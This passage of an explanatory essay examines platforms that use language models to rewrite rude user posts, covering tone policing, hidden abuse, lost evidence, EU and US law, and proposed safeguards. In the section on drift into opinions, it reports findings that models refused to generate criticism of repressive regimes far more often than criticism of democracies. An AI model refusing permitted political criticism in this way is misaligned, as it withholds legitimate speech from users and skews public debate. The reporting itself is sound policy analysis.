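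Language models may add their own bias. According to *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the European civil-society organisation ECNL, LLM training data often under-represents protest and dissident speech. Most platforms also use one of a handful of ready-made models, so the same bias could appear on many sites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, quotes a 2025 declaration in which free-expression experts from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation risks "homogenisation of expression". These warnings concern moderation in general and do not establish that rewriters soften protest more than other speech.

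Many sites already delete rude protest posts, and rewriting a post that would have been deleted leaves the protester better off. But rewriting looks harmless and takes little effort, so a site may also start altering posts it would previously have left alone.

A site can forbid insults and still allow anger. The rewrite "You've ignored this mould for two years and my kid can't breathe" contains no swear words and keeps everything important in the complaint. A site that wants such rewrites has to request them and test whether it gets them as often for tenants' posts as for landlords'.

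### Abusers who look civil

Suppose a man sends a woman 20 insulting messages in a week on a message board, and the board's rewriter turns each into a mild disagreement. She sees only that he often disagrees with her, so she has no reason to block him. If she reports him anyway, a moderator who sees only the published text will find nothing wrong, and her friends may think she is overreacting.

In return, the recipient is spared 20 insults. The service can also punish the sender without involving her. Roblox, for example, still counts a rephrased message as a violation. But penalties may come too late, and she has her own decisions to make, such as whether to meet him. A general notice that the site has reworded a message doesn't help her much, because it looks the same for "Hurry tf up!" as for a slur aimed at her.

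The site could tell a recipient when it has repeatedly rewritten one person's messages to her, and let her open the originals. Any report she makes should automatically include the originals.

### Lost evidence

Removing posts already destroys possible evidence of serious crimes, and EFF cites a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can tell how much has been lost. Rewriting adds the risk that an investigator will mistake a rewritten post for a genuine record.

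The usual advice is to keep the original of a rewritten post. Tech Against Terrorism's *Introduction HR Toolkit* recommends that companies archive removed content so that they can review and reinstate it on appeal, and the same reasoning applies to rewritten posts. However, an archive of offensive posts could leak, so the site needs to limit who can open it and how long it keeps each post.

### From profanity to opinions

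Roblox started by rewriting profanity, and nothing in its announcement suggests that the company wants to change players' opinions. But a few extra words in a prompt might be enough to make a rewriter alter criticism of the government as well as swearing.

It could also happen unintentionally. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined how language models treat political criticism. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026), models refused to generate criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. The Board calls this "censorship by proxy".

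That research studied generating text, not rewriting it. But if a site blocks any post that its model refuses to rewrite, a similar bias would lead the site to soften and publish a rude post about a mayor but block an equally rude one about a dictator.

Any moderation tool could drift in this way, since a word filter can block a president's name as easily as a swear word. But users soon notice a blocked name, while they may not notice a rewriting tool making criticism steadily milder. Outsiders can check for this by submitting pairs of posts that differ only in whom they criticise.

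### The EU Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires hosting services, which store users' content, to give people in the EU reasons when they restrict their posts for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. The duty covers "any restrictions of the visibility of specific items of information", including removal, disabling access and demotion, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

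Rewriting is not on that list, and a company could argue that a rewritten post is as visible as it was before. The stronger argument is probably that rewriting in transit does count, because the words "any" and "including" leave the list open, and the service has in effect removed the original, which only the author can now see, and published another text. No court appears to have settled the question.

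Hidden rewriting most closely resembles shadow banning, which Leerssen defines in *An end to shadow banning?* (2023) as moderation sanctions that the people affected can't detect. The DSA's preamble treats shadow banning as a restriction of visibility. Hidden rewriting would look much the same to the post's author, who would see the original while everyone else read a different version.

If Article 17 applies, the service has to tell the author what it did and why, whether it used automation and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 also requires online platforms (hosting services that spread content to the public) to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a program can't decide a complaint alone. People who reported a post can complain too, which would help someone who wanted abuse removed but found it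 reworded instead. Article 21 lets users take disputes to independent bodies, whose decisions are not binding.

These rights have several gaps:

- If an author freely accepts a suggested wording, the service has probably restricted nothing. If it blocks the post until the author accepts, the block is a restriction.
- A tool that a reader has turned on probably restricts nothing either, as long as the site still displays the original.
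- Article 17 covers only content that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. A service that rewrote harmless posts to make them friendlier might therefore owe authors less of an explanation than one enforcing a ban on swearing. Article 14 partly fills this gap, because it requires services to describe their restrictions and moderation tools in plain language in their terms.
- Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, so the operator of a town message board might owe the porter reasons but no formal complaint system.
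- The preamble excludes private messaging from the definition of online platforms, so users of a private game chat may have no right to complain under Article 20.

Rewriting could also expose a service to legal claims over what its users write. Article 4 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects services that only transmit messages, but only if they do not modify the information. The Act's preamble adds that this protection does not cover content developed under a provider's editorial responsibility. A chat service that rewrites messages in transit may therefore lose protection for those it changes.

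### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law counts as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a post can have two providers.

A site does not lose the protection just by editing a post. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that a site may correct spelling, remove obscenity or trim a post, provided the edit is unrelated to what makes the post unlawful. In the court's example, a site would lose the protection if it deleted "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork.

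Applied to a rewriter, that reasoning would probably give these results:

| Original | Rewrite | Is the site protected? |
|---|---|---|
| "The mayor stole the damn bus money." | "The mayor stole the bus money." | Probably, since the accusation is the user's |
| "No way did the mayor steal the damn bus money." | "The mayor did steal the bus money." | Probably not, since the rewriter created the accusation |
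| "The mayor is a f\*\*\*ing crook." | "The mayor takes bribes." | Doubtful, since the rewriter turned an insult into a specific factual claim |

Courts have disagreed about edits that make unlawful content look lawful. Prosecutors accused Backpage, a classified-ads site, of removing signs of illegality from prostitution ads. In 2016, a California court reasoned that such edits had made illegal ads legal, but other courts reached different conclusions. A rewriter that hides a threat would raise a similar problem.

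Newer guidance on AI leaves open cases that fall between user content and platform content, such as a rewritten post. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) treats content that a user generated as protected and content to which the company "materially contributed" in a harmful way as unprotected. Blends of AI and user input are a grey area, which EFF wanted courts to settle case by case. According to Lawfare, the social network X can argue that a war clip came from the user who posted it, but an answer from X's chatbot Grok about whether the clip is real is new information from X itself.

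A site also cannot easily claim that its rewriter is neutral, because a rewriter is meant to alter content. Fortune (2025) reports that courts have described algorithms as neutral when they organise or match users' content without altering it.

A site that loses Section 230 protection for one rewrite keeps it for the rest of its posts, and whoever sues must still prove their case. But the uncertainty is expensive, because a site with a good defence might have to fight a long lawsuit before a higher court considers it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the ruling that creates this risk, California v. Meta, which held that a company can't immediately appeal when a court denies it Section 230 immunity.

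The First Amendment would give the porter little help, because it restricts governments, not private companies. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Aswad & Carozza on Global Free Expression Standards for Content Moderation* (2026), the Supreme Court held in Moody v. NetChoice that platforms' core moderation decisions are protected expression. Aswad and Carozza describe the concern this raises about how to protect users' own speech.

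That ruling could also work against a platform. If rewriting is the platform's own expression, the platform will find it harder to argue that the rewrite is purely the user's speech. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), another federal appeals court used similar reasoning to deny Section 230 protection for TikTok's recommendations. Choosing words is at least as expressive as choosing videos, but no court appears to have ruled yet on a platform that rewrites posts to make them civil.

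### What rights groups said in 2026

In 2026, civil-liberties and human-rights bodies wrote mostly about automated and LLM moderation in general. In March, after Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for moderation, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They saw potential for fewer wrongful removals and less human exposure to abuse, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They called for independent oversight and published test results.

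In July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made eight recommendations, including using automation to help human moderators instead of replacing them, auditing regularly for bias, and having people decide appeals. It cites leaked Meta documents showing that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards under which companies should automate removals only when they are highly confident in the system's accuracy.

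Both documents were written to address removal. EFF's recommendation on appeals, for instance, refers to content that a company has "wrongfully removed". Read literally, it would not help the porter, whose post is still online. The standard for rewriting should arguably be higher than for removal, because a mistaken rewrite can both silence someone and attribute to them an opinion they don't hold.

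On 1 October, the Oversight Board asked for public comments on LLM moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) covers human review, bias, languages with little training data, transparency to users, appeals and audits. It does not mention rewriting, although most of its questions could easily be extended to cover it. In its response, CyberWell (2026), a group that monitors online antisemitism, stresses that coded language and jokes can make hateful posts look harmless, which adds to the risk that a rewriter lets hate through in polite words.

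### Safeguards

Suggesting a rewrite to the author before publication answers more of these objections than any other single measure. A service that insists on rewriting in transit needs nearly everything in this table:

| Objection | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Hidden editing | Show the author the exact published wording and the rule behind the change, and label the post as reworded |
| Coerced editing | Let the author reject the rewrite, write another version or withdraw the post |
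| A false opinion under the author's name | Let the author take the rewrite down at once, have a person review any complaint, and send the correction to everyone who replied |
| Tone policing | Instruct the rewriter to keep anger, blame and urgency, and publish error rates by dialect, group and side of a dispute |
| Abusers who look civil | Count rewritten messages as violations, warn people who are repeatedly targeted, and let them see and report the originals |
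| Lost evidence | Send possible threats to a person first, and keep each original under restricted access for at least as long as anyone can appeal |
| Drift into opinions | Publish a short list of what the rewriter may change, announce every addition, and let outside auditors test it with matched political posts |
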